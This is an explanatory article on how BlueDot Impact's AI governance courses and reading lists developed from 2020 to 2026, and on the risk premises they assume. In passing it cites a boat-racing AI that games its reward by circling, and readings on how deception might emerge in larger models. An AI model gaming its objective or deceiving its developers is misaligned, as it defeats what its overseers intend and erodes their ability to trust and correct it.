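# AI governance and policy courses in AI safety education

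## AI governance, alignment and the introductory safety course

AI governance is the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the study of these. Since about 2020, educators worried about very large dangers from AI have taught the subject to newcomers, usually alongside a technical course on the same dangers. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the best documented of these governance courses, which is online and free. The course, called *Frontier AI Governance* in late 2026, covers the public and institutional decisions that steer frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On the course page, the organisers tell applicants not to expect corporate compliance or company rules on using AI.

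### Two kinds of question

Alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a small example. Programmers trained an AI to race a boat in a video game, but it learned to drive in circles because circling earned it reward. The difficulty is to specify or teach a goal so that a system good at finding unexpected solutions does not find one its developers didn't want. This problem becomes more serious as AI systems take on more important tasks.

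BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, the second unit of the 2026 course, opens with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident raises governance questions that no improvement to the model itself would settle, such as whether the law required anyone to report it and who could have done anything about it. In the assigned article, Arnold and Llerena conclude that the legal position is "unclear". BlueDot asks participants to keep in mind that an institution may have the legal authority to act but lack the staff, access or technical skill to do it.

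Dafoe distinguishes the two fields in much the same way. In the agenda, AI safety concerns how developers build AI, and governance concerns the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. But *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) gives "governance" two senses. It can mean the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, or a *good* set of such processes, where good usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Dafoe's later handbook chapter, *AI Governance* (2022), combines a neutral part (the norms and institutions that shape AI) with a purposeful one (the efforts "to make it go well"). BlueDot Impact includes that chapter in *State of Play at the Frontier*, the opening unit of its 2026 course. Newcomers therefore start with a definition that already includes a goal, and need other readings to work out what going well would mean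 and for whom.

Two more terms recur in the course readings. Transformative AI usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Dafoe's agenda uses a somewhat lower threshold of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He reasons that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people either. The alignment community is the loose collection of researchers, funders, forums and groups that formed around concern about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Governance research developed among the same people. Dafoe wrote the agenda for readers who prioritize extreme stakes, and he thanked several well-known alignment researchers for their help, including Jan Leike and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

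### Why a safe method might not be enough

Suppose a research group found a way to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Other developers, including those trying to catch up, would still have to adopt it before anyone released a dangerous system built without it. Much of the alignment community's interest in governance comes from doubts about whether they would.

Dafoe's agenda describes a scenario in which, a year from now, a leading lab concludes that a big push would give it superhuman ability in a strategic field, such as hacking, persuasion or AI research, within 6 to 24 months. The lab does not know which ability will arrive first, or how hard it will be to build the system safely. If it has close rivals, it is in what Dafoe calls a race, where getting ahead brings such large gains that every competitor has reason to trade other values for speed. Safety may depend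 above all on great caution before anyone deploys a powerful system, but a cautious developer risks falling behind in a race. In *AI Governance*, an essay on how research in the field might do good, Dafoe (2020) writes that developers who believe the winner takes all have a strong incentive to "cut corners".

How strong that incentive is depends partly on what safety costs, and Dafoe does not pretend to know. The agenda sorts opinion into bands:

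| View of the problem | Cost of preventing catastrophe, as a share of the system's cost |
|---|---|
| Easy | about 1–10% |
| Medium | perhaps 10–100% |
| Hard or near impossible | more than 100%, possibly much more |

For a system that costs $1 billion to develop, making it safe could cost anywhere from an extra $10 million, which a company might pay to protect its reputation, to an extra billion or more, which would give a careless rival a large lead. Between these extremes, people disagree about what companies would do. Some think they will pay, for the same reason that builders do not want their bridges to fall down. Others expect them to start paying after a few accidents have led to lawsuits and regulation, or expect the world to muddle through as it has with nuclear weapons. The most pessimistic expect companies to neglect safety because of profit, ambition and overconfidence. Dafoe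 considers that outcome most likely if reckless development causes no survivable accidents to serve as a warning, and if a moderate difference in effort makes a very large difference to safety. A lab might then easily make a finished system safe if it had two years to work on it, but have almost no chance otherwise.

The claim that alignment is not enough depends on certain conditions. According to Dafoe, if safety takes little away from performance, and slightly better performance brings little extra money or power, the world can probably cope without radical new institutions. The 2020 essay adds that the two kinds of work can substitute for each other, since progress in managing competition reduces the need for safety research, and vice versa. A reader who expects safety to take little away from performance can accept every step of the race argument and still think that governance needs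 only modest attention.

Another argument does not depend on how much developers must give up for safety. The agenda names four sources of catastrophe: entrenched totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition. Only the third requires alignment to fail. A surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator intends is aligned in the narrow sense. In the essay, Dafoe compares such dangers with those of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, none of which a safety inspector could have prevented by stopping one negligent engineer. Dafoe calls these structural risks, to distinguish them from accidents and deliberate misuse. This argument seems stronger, because it holds even if technical alignment research fully succeeds. It also makes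 the subject enormous, since it brings in nuclear deterrence, inequality and the health of democratic debate, so anyone planning an eight-week syllabus must decide what to leave out.

Dafoe writes in the agenda that building the right institutions is plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks, and that without them it may take "a technical miracle" to come through safely. The race argument supports necessity fairly well, given its conditions, but sufficiency is harder to accept because a regulator can only get developers to use a safe method if one exists. Dafoe says in the preface that the agenda's focus on extreme risks does not imply that they are probable.

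Dafoe's 2020 essay also gives a reason to teach governance to beginners rather than just pay experts to write plans. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in things other than the written findings: the expertise researchers acquire, their standing and connections, and the training and placing of junior people. The essay's example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs as early as 1913, which helped people like the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. But the outcome after the war depended on particular negotiators, technical details, espionage and relations between Washington and Moscow, none of which anyone could have planned for decades ahead. Dafoe concludes that any plan for controlling AI written many years in advance is almost sure to fail, and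 that the field should develop competent, trusted people who can write one when the time comes. The 80% is a personal estimate and the nuclear story is a single case, but the theory gives introductory courses a purpose even while experts disagree about policy.

### How a cohort course works

A cohort is a group of participants who start together and keep to the same timetable. BlueDot Impact rejects some applicants, and according to *Running versions of BlueDot Impact's courses*, an official local cohort cannot go ahead if too few applicants meet its standard. According to BlueDot Impact's description of its courses in 2026, those accepted join a group of about eight. They read, do written exercises, and meet by video call for a two-hour discussion of each unit.

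Organisers ask every participant to do the core readings, and the optional readings are for those with extra time or interest. In December 2026, the unit that begins with Hugging Face had six core readings, with 2 hours 50 minutes allowed in total, and four optional ones.

A facilitator leads the discussion, and there are no lectures. *Why facilitate?*, a recruitment page from when BlueDot taught under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, describes the job. Facilitators had to know the curriculum and have worked in a relevant area. They spent two weeks training to lead discussions, with no further instruction in AI safety, and received a step-by-step guide to each session, which they could adapt to their group. BlueDot paid them £1,180 per group for the whole course. BlueDot Impact's account of its teaching methods describes a typical exercise, in which participants present case studies and debate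 the merits of each.

For several years, a project followed the discussions. *AI Governance Course*, the 2021 announcement of the first governance programme, describes eight weeks of readings and a four-week final project, and BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses?* gives the same division. Participants reported to their group every week and presented the result at the end. BlueDot hoped for new public writing, a new organisation or advocacy, and told people that following a tutorial or applying for another course would not count. The 2026 course has six units, taken over six weeks or six days, and ends with a written plan. In the last unit, BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, each participant writes down what they believe about AI governance, which two or three uncertainties would change their mind, what needs doing, and what they will do in the next 30 days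 and the next six months. The group then looks for the strongest argument against the plan.

### The reading list as a frame and as evidence

Participants read for only two or three hours a week, so each core text makes up a large share of what they see. *How educational courses help build fields*, by a BlueDot co-founder, says that whoever makes a curriculum is "framing the problems in your field as you see them" and helping others adopt the same model of what is going on. It presents this as an advantage. In 2020, by the same account, newcomers were usually told to read everything on an online forum for alignment research or to talk to researchers, and everyone had to build a mental picture of the field from scratch. With a common syllabus, people could at least disagree about the same things. The co-founder thinks full consensus on a curriculum is impossible and welcomes critics.

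A shared picture of the field leaves some things out, however, and it is hard for a beginner to notice what is missing. A commenter on that post pointed out that BlueDot's alignment course had dropped agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are. The commenter thought the decision was reasonable, given how soon powerful AI might arrive, but someone who takes the course after the cut may not learn that this research exists.

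The governance courses also build in some assumptions. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's published record of that year's core readings, lists two successive weeks whose titles begin "Closing regulatory gaps", one through non-proliferation and the other through international agreements. These titles presuppose that the gaps exist and that somebody should close them. The division between core and optional readings can also leave an assumption unchallenged. In the December 2026 unit, the optional readings include an article by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which argues that the story of an "AI race" rests on thin evidence and is partly self-fulfilling. A participant could finish the required work without meeting that objection to a premise on which much of Dafoe's case depends.

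Syllabuses from three periods can be compared. The 2023 syllabus, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, is a second-hand source whose compiler added one reading and labelled it as an addition. The 2024–25 syllabus is BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025), last updated in April 2025. Its organisers say the course will cover risks, then standards and regulation, then foreign policy, and they acknowledge "much uncertainty and debate" about all of it. The 2026 material consists of BlueDot's pages for individual units. Each source shows the course only as it was at one moment. In March 2026, the main readings for one BlueDot unit included an essay arguing that AI policy is now in "triage mode", but by December the essay had become optional.

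A reading list like this is good evidence of what organisers thought worth a beginner's time, but much weaker evidence of what happened in the course. Participants may skip a core reading, and a teacher may assign a text so that the group can criticise it. Facilitators were free to change the session plans, so two groups with the same list could have had quite different discussions. It is even harder to infer what participants believed afterwards. BlueDot aimed its courses at people who already recognised the risks of new technologies, and according to its co-founder, most participants in its early AI safety course had read a book or a few blog posts on the subject before applying. Participants who finished the course worried about AI may well have been just as worried when they applied.

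## How the governance courses were launched and rewritten, 2020 to 2026

### Reading lists before the course

In 2020 AI governance had no standard textbook and no online course for people concerned about its long-term stakes. Researchers and student organisers instead passed around reading lists as shared documents. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had made one with nine topics and two or three readings on each. EA Oxford, a local effective altruism group, used it for a reading group in spring 2020.

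The group covered one topic a week. Members read for about two hours and wrote comments in a shared document, then met for an hour-long call to summarise each piece and discuss their comments. Five people, counting the organiser, came nearly every week, and about ten came at some point. The organiser had advertised mainly to people who had finished a longer programme on effective altruism, partly because the organiser was new to the subject too. One member decided afterwards that AI governance was not the right career for them, which the organiser counted as a success.

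In the same year, *Reading Guide for the Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Maas, Flynn and Fischer, 2020) collected readings for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The guide was version 0.98, so it was presumably still a draft.

By 2021 such lists were common enough that one researcher began a list of them and was surprised by how many there were. Compilers also borrowed from each other's lists. One named four earlier lists, including one from the Oxford group, as sources for a 2021 syllabus. That syllabus began with an introduction based on Dafoe's essay and research agenda, then covered forecasting, China, the relation between near-term and long-term risks, and public opinion in the United States.

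The readings on some of these topics presented a disagreement. For forecasting, participants read an OpenAI analysis estimating that the computing power used by leading models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and treating this as a reason to expect much more capable AI soon. They then read a reply that drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. For China, they read the researcher Jeffrey Ding's testimony that the country was not about to overtake the United States in AI. The unit on public opinion used a survey of 2,000 Americans. The compiler never settled the remaining topics, and later wrote at the top that the syllabus was old and not very good, and linked to a newer one.

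Most of these topics concern the conditions under which AI would be governed, such as when powerful systems might arrive, which country leads, and what voters want. Later courses focused more on what governments and companies should do about AI. None of the three BlueDot syllabuses whose unit titles survive has a separate unit on forecasting, China or public opinion.

### From one week to a separate course

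The first full governance course grew out of a course on alignment. A Cambridge reading group on technical alignment papers kept losing newcomers because they could not follow the discussion, and its regular members had to keep explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge and Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the University of Cambridge, designed an introductory course to prepare people for the group. When the pandemic came, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people applied for the second round. The latest round as of October 2021 had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

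Ngo designed the curriculum around existing articles and videos. Someone who had worked on RAISE, an earlier, unsuccessful attempt at an AI safety course, thought this was why the Cambridge course was succeeding, and was baffled not to have had the same idea. Ngo explained that the format came from other effective altruism programmes at universities, and that there had been no time to write much new material. The method probably suited governance even better, since several people had already chosen readings on the subject.

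The alignment course that Ngo and Erwan announced in October 2021 had seven weeks of content, the last of which covered governance. That week had four core readings, which the organisers expected to take a little over two hours: Dafoe's 2020 essay, part of Jesse Clifton's research agenda on failures of cooperation, Luke Muehlhauser's review of grants in AI governance, and most of Nick Bostrom's paper on technologies that could devastate civilisation. Bostrom's paper accounted for an hour of that estimate.

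Below the announcement, the organisers wrote that they also hoped to offer a governance track, which would suit people from a wider range of academic backgrounds. When a reader asked for the reading list, they posted a rough one that would replace weeks 5 to 7 of the alignment course. Those weeks covered ways of splitting up hard tasks so that people can supervise AI on them, other approaches to safety such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and governance. The plan treated governance as a specialisation within alignment. Participants on the governance track would still have spent the first four weeks, more than half the course, with everyone else, studying artificial general intelligence, misaligned goals, routes to catastrophe and training AI on human data.

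The plan changed within about six weeks. On 29 November 2021 the organisers released a separate governance curriculum. In the announcement, *AI Governance Course*, the organiser explained that many people were interested in governing transformative AI, but there was no "scalable introduction" with enough breadth, depth and context, or with anyone to hold learners to their reading. The organiser also wanted to tell people about careers. The course would have eight weeks of reading and a four-week project, taking two to four hours a week, with talks as well. The organiser described it as an 11-week course, although the two parts add up to twelve, so they may have overlapped by a week. Over 11 weeks, that is 22 to 44 hours in total.

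The launch syllabus is no longer available in the announcement. Its author later removed it as largely outdated, from the original post and from *AI Governance Fundamentals*, the copy on LessWrong, a discussion site popular in the alignment community. Even before that, the full version was hard to find. One commenter under the *AI Governance Course* announcement reached it only through a link inside a link in a footnote. Without the syllabus, it is impossible to tell how the eight weeks were divided, or how much of the alignment material the organisers kept when they gave up the shared-weeks plan.

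One episode of the course's podcast, labelled "Week 4", is a reading of the sections on international security and ideal governance from Dafoe's research agenda. It probably comes from an earlier syllabus, now lost, because the July 2023 syllabus covered standards and regulation in the fourth week and Dafoe's agenda in the seventh. The July 2023 list, as *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* records it, also has several texts that BlueDot wrote in 2022, including an essay on global vulnerability, an overview of how governments cooperate, and guides to careers in AI strategy, American policy and European policy. BlueDot most likely commissioned or wrote these for the earlier course and kept them. If so, the lost syllabus gave some space to international politics and career advice, but the evidence is too thin to be more exact.

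### BlueDot Impact and the change of name

The team behind these courses left EA Cambridge in 2022 and founded BlueDot Impact. They had also been running a course on alternative proteins, and wanted an organisation that only ran courses. In the founding announcement, BlueDot Impact described its purpose as getting more people to work on some of the world's most pressing problems in an informed way. Over the preceding months, the team had worked with teaching specialists to try to make the discussions more engaging, and had begun to formalise how it designed a course.

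BlueDot Impact continued to teach alignment and governance separately, but its alignment course still included some governance. The alignment course announced for February to April 2023 kept the same format of eight weeks of reading and a four-week project. According to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023), week 7 covered governance by default, though a group could study agent foundations instead. Reynolds, a facilitator, preferred governance, but the group chose agent foundations.

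A participant could therefore finish the alignment course in 2023 without any reading on governance. The governance week had also changed a good deal since 2021. Of the six core readings Reynolds lists for it, only Dafoe's essay was in the October 2021 version. The others included pieces on computing power, information security and how governments might monitor AI development. Clifton's agenda had moved to the alternative week on agent foundations. The governance week had become more practical and no longer included Bostrom's very general argument about dangerous technologies.

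The rebuilt governance course started in July 2023. In the announcement, BlueDot Impact (2023) pointed to growing interest in how governance could reduce extreme risks, and to how hard it was for newcomers to get up to speed. BlueDot asked participants for about five hours a week over 12 weeks, or around 60 hours in total, well above the 2021 course. Each week included an hour for asking an expert questions. BlueDot grouped participants by policy experience. It thought the course would most benefit people with policy experience, people with technical backgrounds and people early in their careers, but expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of these groups.

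The new curriculum seems to have had no single author. Ngo created and maintained the alignment curriculum, but *You can now listen to the AI Safety Fundamentals courses* attributes the governance one to "a wide range of stakeholders". On a later course page, also titled *AI Governance Course*, BlueDot credited experts at the University of Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anderljung had made the 2020 list at the Centre, and a paper led by Anderljung on regulating frontier AI was one of the 2023 core readings. So there was some continuity of people and institutions, but it is difficult to trace a given choice to anyone.

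Its structure follows a strategic argument. In an overview of the curriculum, BlueDot Impact (2023) set out two main ways to extend safety rules beyond the developers who already follow them. A group of cautious actors could get ahead of others and use its lead to reduce risks, or it could bring more actors into the group, perhaps through treaties that allow compliance to be checked without exposing secrets. These two approaches became the units on non-proliferation and on international agreements. Proposals that fitted neither, such as slowing AI down or building a shared international laboratory modelled on CERN, went into a seventh week, which BlueDot described as a brief overview so that participants would know what other people were discussing.

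The organisers estimated that the core readings in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* would take 695 minutes over eight weeks. The first three weeks, on machine learning, risks and the difficulty of making AI safe, accounted for 260 of those minutes, or 37%. The course therefore still spent much of its reading on technology and risk before turning to policy, as the 2021 plan for a shared track would have done. In the project phase, participants who chose a track on field building (turning a new subject into a profession) read about how public health had developed as a field.

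In the same announcement, BlueDot Impact said it had renamed its website from "AGI Safety Fundamentals" to "AI Safety Fundamentals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. BlueDot Impact gave no reasons for the change there, but promised to explain it in another post within a week.

Two explanations seem plausible, though both are inferences. The simpler one is that the organisers wanted to attract civil servants and policy researchers. "AGI" might have sounded speculative or obscure to them, whereas everyone had heard of AI by mid-2023. The other is that the organisers were responding to early critics, who feared that a course about AGI would draw attention to it and inspire some people to build it faster. One of the founders later thought that this fear had been reasonable before ChatGPT but mattered much less once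 newspapers were discussing AGI every week. The renaming came after that change, which makes the first explanation more likely.

In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) still listed curricula on alignment and governance under the old name, "AGI Safety Fundamentals". BlueDot itself returned to the term "AGI" after the 2023 name change. By 2026 it recommended that newcomers start with a course called *AGI Strategy*, and the organisers described the governance course as being about AGI and superintelligence.

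### The unit titles side by side

The unit titles of three versions survive in full, in BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* (2023), its *AI Governance (2024-2025)* (2024) and its menu for the 2026 course.

| Unit | 2023 | 2024–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to Machine Learning | How AI Systems Work | State of Play at the Frontier |
| 2 | Introduction to potential catastrophic risks from AI | The Promise and Perils of AI | Power, Windows, and Dependencies |
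| 3 | Challenges in achieving AI safety | Foundations of AI Governance | The Proposal Landscape |
| 4 | AI standards and regulations | The AI Policy Toolkit | Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit |
| 5 | Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation | How AI is Governed Today | Contested Questions in AI Governance |
| 6 | Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements | Governance at Frontier AI Companies | Finding Your Leverage Point |
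| 7 | Additional proposals | Proposals to Govern AI | |
| 8 | Career Advice | Contributing to AI Governance | |
| 9 | Projects | | |

Unit titles are only a rough guide to content, because a topic can lose its unit and still take up several readings elsewhere. But the titles do show which topics the organisers thought deserved their own week, and in what order.

### The 2024–25 rewrite

The 2023 course had a whole unit on why AI safety is technically hard. The 2024–25 version dropped that unit and began governance a week earlier. It also dropped the separate units on non-proliferation and international agreements, and the strategic argument that had connected them no longer shaped the syllabus. The seventh week covered proposals of every kind.

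Three new units before the proposals covered the foundations of the subject, the tools available to policymakers, and the rules already in force. Company governance also got its own unit. In 2023 it had been part of the "additional proposals" week, where an hour of reading covered OpenAI's charter, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies could do, and several other policy ideas. The risk unit's new name included AI's "promise" as well as its perils.

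This looks like a shift from arguing for a strategy to surveying a field. BlueDot did not explain the change on the 2024 course page, *AI Governance Course*, which mainly covered who should take the course, what they would gain from it, how it worked and how to apply. Part of the reason may be that there was more to survey. On 13 May 2024 BlueDot Impact (2024) released audio versions of new readings, including a summary of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and a declaration on frontier AI signed by governments including the United States, India and China. The declaration came out of a summit in Britain in November 2023, so a course written in the first half of that year could not have included a reading on it. The date of the audio release suggests that the new syllabus was in use by about May 2024.

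The organisers changed the content more than the format. The course still ran for 12 weeks at about five hours a week, with eight weeks of study and a project. Live sessions grew from an hour and a half to two hours, and each participant joined a group with around five others. BlueDot said on the course page, *AI Governance Course*, that the course cost it roughly £600 per participant, and invited people to pay afterwards what it had been worth to them. It planned to run a new round every three or four months.

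As late as 2025, BlueDot Impact's official summary still listed foreign policy as part of the course. This fits the 2023 units, but none of the 2024–25 unit titles mentions foreign policy, so the summary is probably left over from the older course.

### A shorter and more selective course

After 2024 the organisers also introduced a compressed version of the course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, for policy professionals who had to learn the subject quickly, technical people changing careers and students who had already studied some kind of governance. They encouraged anyone else interested in AI governance to apply. When it had trained about 3,500 people, BlueDot Impact dropped the name "AI Safety Fundamentals" from its website and combined its separate course sites under its own name, because maintaining several sites had divided its technical staff's time and limited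 what it could offer participants.

By December 2025, BlueDot Impact had also shortened its standard governance course, which it advertised as taking less than 30 hours, about half the 2023 total. In its 2026 course list, BlueDot Impact called the course *Frontier AI Governance*, gave its length as 25 hours, and advised people to take *AGI Strategy* first. *AGI Strategy*, also 25 hours long, covers the incentives and risks in AI development and ways to contribute.

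BlueDot Impact went further in its 2026 blog post *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?* It called *AGI Strategy* a prerequisite and warned that finishing it did not guarantee a place. BlueDot was rejecting about 75% of applicants, most of whom it thought had applied to the wrong course. It advised people interested in biased hiring software or measures of fairness, for instance, to look for a course on AI ethics. In 2023 BlueDot had turned people away for lack of room. Now it also wanted applicants who would act on what they learned within six months, and it described the course as "a pipeline into the institutions that govern frontier AI".

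These reasons help to explain the 2026 units. The syllabus no longer has a unit on how AI works or one named for AI's risks. Both would have repeated material from the prerequisite, although BlueDot does not give this as its reason for dropping them. The first unit starts with how to evaluate claims about frontier models. According to BlueDot Impact's course menu, participants look at METR, which tests what AI models can do; Epoch, which tracks trends in AI; and a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Company governance no longer has its own unit, but part of it seems to have moved into the first unit, under the heading "Beyond Corporate Promises".

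Proposals moved up from the seventh unit to the third. The next unit, on races, concentrated power and "governance in the limit", has no equivalent among the earlier titles. In it, the organisers allow 2 hours 20 minutes for the intelligence explosion, a possible period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI. Career advice, which came near the end of every earlier version, is now about finding a "leverage point".

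The unit on contested questions is also new, and in the menu BlueDot Impact marks three of its five questions as work in progress: whether international governance has any prospects, how much direct control governments should have over AGI, and how to handle the geopolitics of dangerous capabilities that also have peaceful uses. The other two are how to treat open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whether anyone should slow down frontier development. In 2023, BlueDot organised two weeks around ways to close regulatory gaps. One of these was international governance, whose prospects BlueDot was presenting as an open question by 2026.

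The course had grown again by December 2026, when BlueDot Impact was advertising 40 hours over six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion. That is about as many hours as the eight study weeks of the 2023 course, excluding its project. BlueDot had also dropped the requirement to take another course first, and said only that some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks would help.

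The organisers removed the introductory units when most participants would already have taken *AGI Strategy*, and did not restore them when they stopped requiring that course. Someone who applies directly from a law firm or a ministry may now start with how to read a model's test results, without an earlier unit on how such a model works or why people think it is dangerous. The selection process may filter out anyone who would struggle, but the course now depends more on what participants already believe about AI when they arrive.

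### Versions by other groups

BlueDot Impact published its syllabuses openly, and many people have used them without joining an official cohort. In 2023, when someone with limited English asked whether they could take the course without live discussions, BlueDot told them to work through the curriculum in their own time. On its 2024 page, *AI Governance Course*, BlueDot also invited student societies, workplaces and groups of friends to run their own versions, and offered them its session plans.

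Local groups adapted the format. One in Toronto read the governance curriculum during its meetings and discussed each piece after finishing it, so nobody had to prepare. Harvard's AI safety student team, AISST, made more substantial changes. Its draft syllabus for a policy fellowship began with three readings from the first week of BlueDot's 2023 course. One was a video on neural networks, of which AISST assigned only the first twelve and a half minutes. AISST also added a newer article arguing that AI progress was unlikely to slow down.

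One person who worked through Harvard's version explained why in *Governance Course—Week 1 Reflections*. They had already taken an alignment course that an MIT student group had adapted from BlueDot's, and had become pessimistic that alignment researchers would succeed before powerful AI arrived. They studied governance to try to give those researchers more time. This is only one case, but it is close to the path the organisers had in mind in 2021, when they first planned governance as a branch of the alignment course.

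MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still follows the older arrangement. The eight-week reading group covers policy after machine learning, misalignment and technical safety methods. It has the name that BlueDot formerly used for its own website, and the students assign no work outside the weekly meetings.

BlueDot's governance course has also become a first step towards more specialised ones. It counts as enough background for the *Canadian AI Policy Course*, which prepares people early in their careers to join policy discussions in Canada. The Canadian course can therefore concentrate on Canadian institutions instead of teaching the risks from scratch.

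*Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* describes a more advanced course. Like BlueDot's course, it combines discussion sessions with a final project, which lasts three weeks. After a session on technical alignment, it covers subjects that never had their own units at BlueDot, such as disinformation, the destabilising of political institutions, and warfare. A later session compares how different countries approach AI policy. The organisers seem to have wanted a wider range of political subjects than BlueDot's introductory course offered.

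In August 2025 someone also added the course to the learning hub of Britain's National Health Service, under the title BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025). The entry repeats the old summary, including the part about foreign policy. It had no user ratings, and it does not show whether health service staff took the course.

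## The risk premises the courses start from

Anyone who wants governments to license the most capable AI models must already believe several things about them: that they could do great harm, that this could happen fairly soon, and that the companies building them will not prevent it unaided. Claims of this kind are risk premises. A policy argument needs them, whether or not a course gives reasons to accept them. BlueDot's policy units need five:

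1. Very capable AI may come soon.
2. It could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, deliberate misuse, war or concentrated power.
3. A few competing developers control the frontier.
4. Competition makes voluntary restraint by those developers unreliable.
5. These dangers deserve priority over the harms AI already does.

The courses start from four premises. The first is that AI will improve too quickly for governments to wait and see what goes wrong before they legislate. The second is that only a few large companies can build frontier models, so rules for those companies would cover most of the developers that matter. The third is that competition tempts these companies to take risks, so their published promises may not be enough. The fourth is that preventing catastrophe should take priority. A reader could accept the first three and still think that a regulator with a small staff should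 begin with the wrongful arrests that faulty face recognition causes.

In 2023, the overview in BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* stated that machine learning had advanced rapidly and that further advances threatened catastrophe. Its examples were powerful AIs in conflict with human interests, AI-assisted bioterrorism, and conflict that AI makes worse.

### What the syllabuses argue and what they assume

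The table shows what kind of reading supports each premise. The 2021 entries are based on the unfinished reading list with units on forecasting and China, because the syllabus of the first full course is lost. The 2024–25 entries on developers and competition are based mostly on unit titles, so they are the least certain.

| Premise | 2021 reading list | 2023 | 2024–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
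| Very capable AI may come soon | Core readings for and against | A case from recent progress | Core readings for, and one against | An assumption at first, then evidence and doubts in Unit 4 |
| It could cause catastrophe | Core readings for; optional critic | Two weeks of readings for | Part of one unit | One incident as evidence; a core critic of the focus on control |
| A few developers control the frontier | Hardly covered | Assumption | Assumption | Assumption, with doubts under open weights |
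| Competition undermines restraint | Core readings for | Core readings for, and a partial critic | Mostly an assumption | Mostly an assumption; optional critic |
| Priority over present harms | Core readings question the division | Assumption | Assumption; optional readings on present harms | Assumption, through the course's scope |

The 2021 list left timing more open than the other three did. Its compiler asked when, "if ever", AI would transform society as drastically as the industrial revolution. Participants read a survey of machine learning researchers' forecasts, OpenAI's analysis of computing trends, and a reply to that analysis by Ben Garfinkel, a governance researcher.

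The same list had a unit on near-term and long-term risks. In one core reading, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for breaking down the division between the two. In the other, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone considered how much tension there is between them. An optional podcast gave reasons why people worried about the distant future should work on current policy. None of the three later BlueDot syllabuses has such a unit.

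A 2020 interview with Garfinkel on the classic arguments for AI risk also appeared among the optional readings, in a rough draft at the end of the list. Garfinkel complained that these arguments relied on a sudden jump from modest systems to an overwhelmingly powerful one, and treated a system's abilities and its goals as things engineers would develop separately. If abilities grow gradually, and a system with badly wrong goals is also a poor product, developers have more chances to notice a mistake and correct it. Misalignment could still do harm, but someone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why the earlier, smaller failures would not lead people to fix the problem.

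By 2023 the balance had changed, and *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* allotted 80 minutes to a week on catastrophic risks and 80 to a week on why safety is hard, together 23% of the core reading time. Participants read about specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as stated but misses the purpose, as a boat-racing AI did. They also read Jacob Steinhardt on how deception might emerge in larger models, Holden Karnofsky on why safety is hard to measure, and a BlueDot compilation on how misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe. In an essay assigned for the same week, Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that nobody was "on the ball" on alignment.

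None of the core titles in those two weeks is plainly sceptical. The closest is probably Vael Gates's account of how AI researchers see current and future systems, since many of those researchers were unconvinced. BlueDot named Garfinkel among the people who had given input on the course, and assigned Garfinkel's tour of cryptographic technologies, which bears on how countries might check each other's compliance with a treaty. But the core list did not include Garfinkel's interview on the classic arguments.

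The 2023 reading list was a little more balanced on competition. Participants read Karnofsky's "Racing through a minefield", about developers who must choose between speed and caution. Two weeks later they read Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI", which disputes that an arms race makes slowing down hopeless.

BlueDot Impact's 2024–25 rewrite replaced two weeks on risk with one unit, *The Promise and Perils of AI*, but cut the reading time only from 2 hours 40 minutes to 2 hours 20. The subject matter changed more. Only three of the seven core readings are plainly about danger: an overview of AI's risks, a report on the future risks of frontier AI, and an introduction to alignment. Three others cover why people build AI and what it might do for the world, including "Machines of Loving Grace", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

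The last core reading is "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve", in which Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang collect technical, social and economic reasons for doubt. BlueDot's 2023 core list included no such direct challenge to a risk premise. The piece concerns timing and economic effects, though, so a participant could agree with all of it and still fear that a terrorist could misuse a capable chatbot. BlueDot treated the case for misalignment less critically. Its podcast of the course readings introduces the alignment article with the sentence "To solve rogue AIs, we'll have to align them", which assumes the problem exists.

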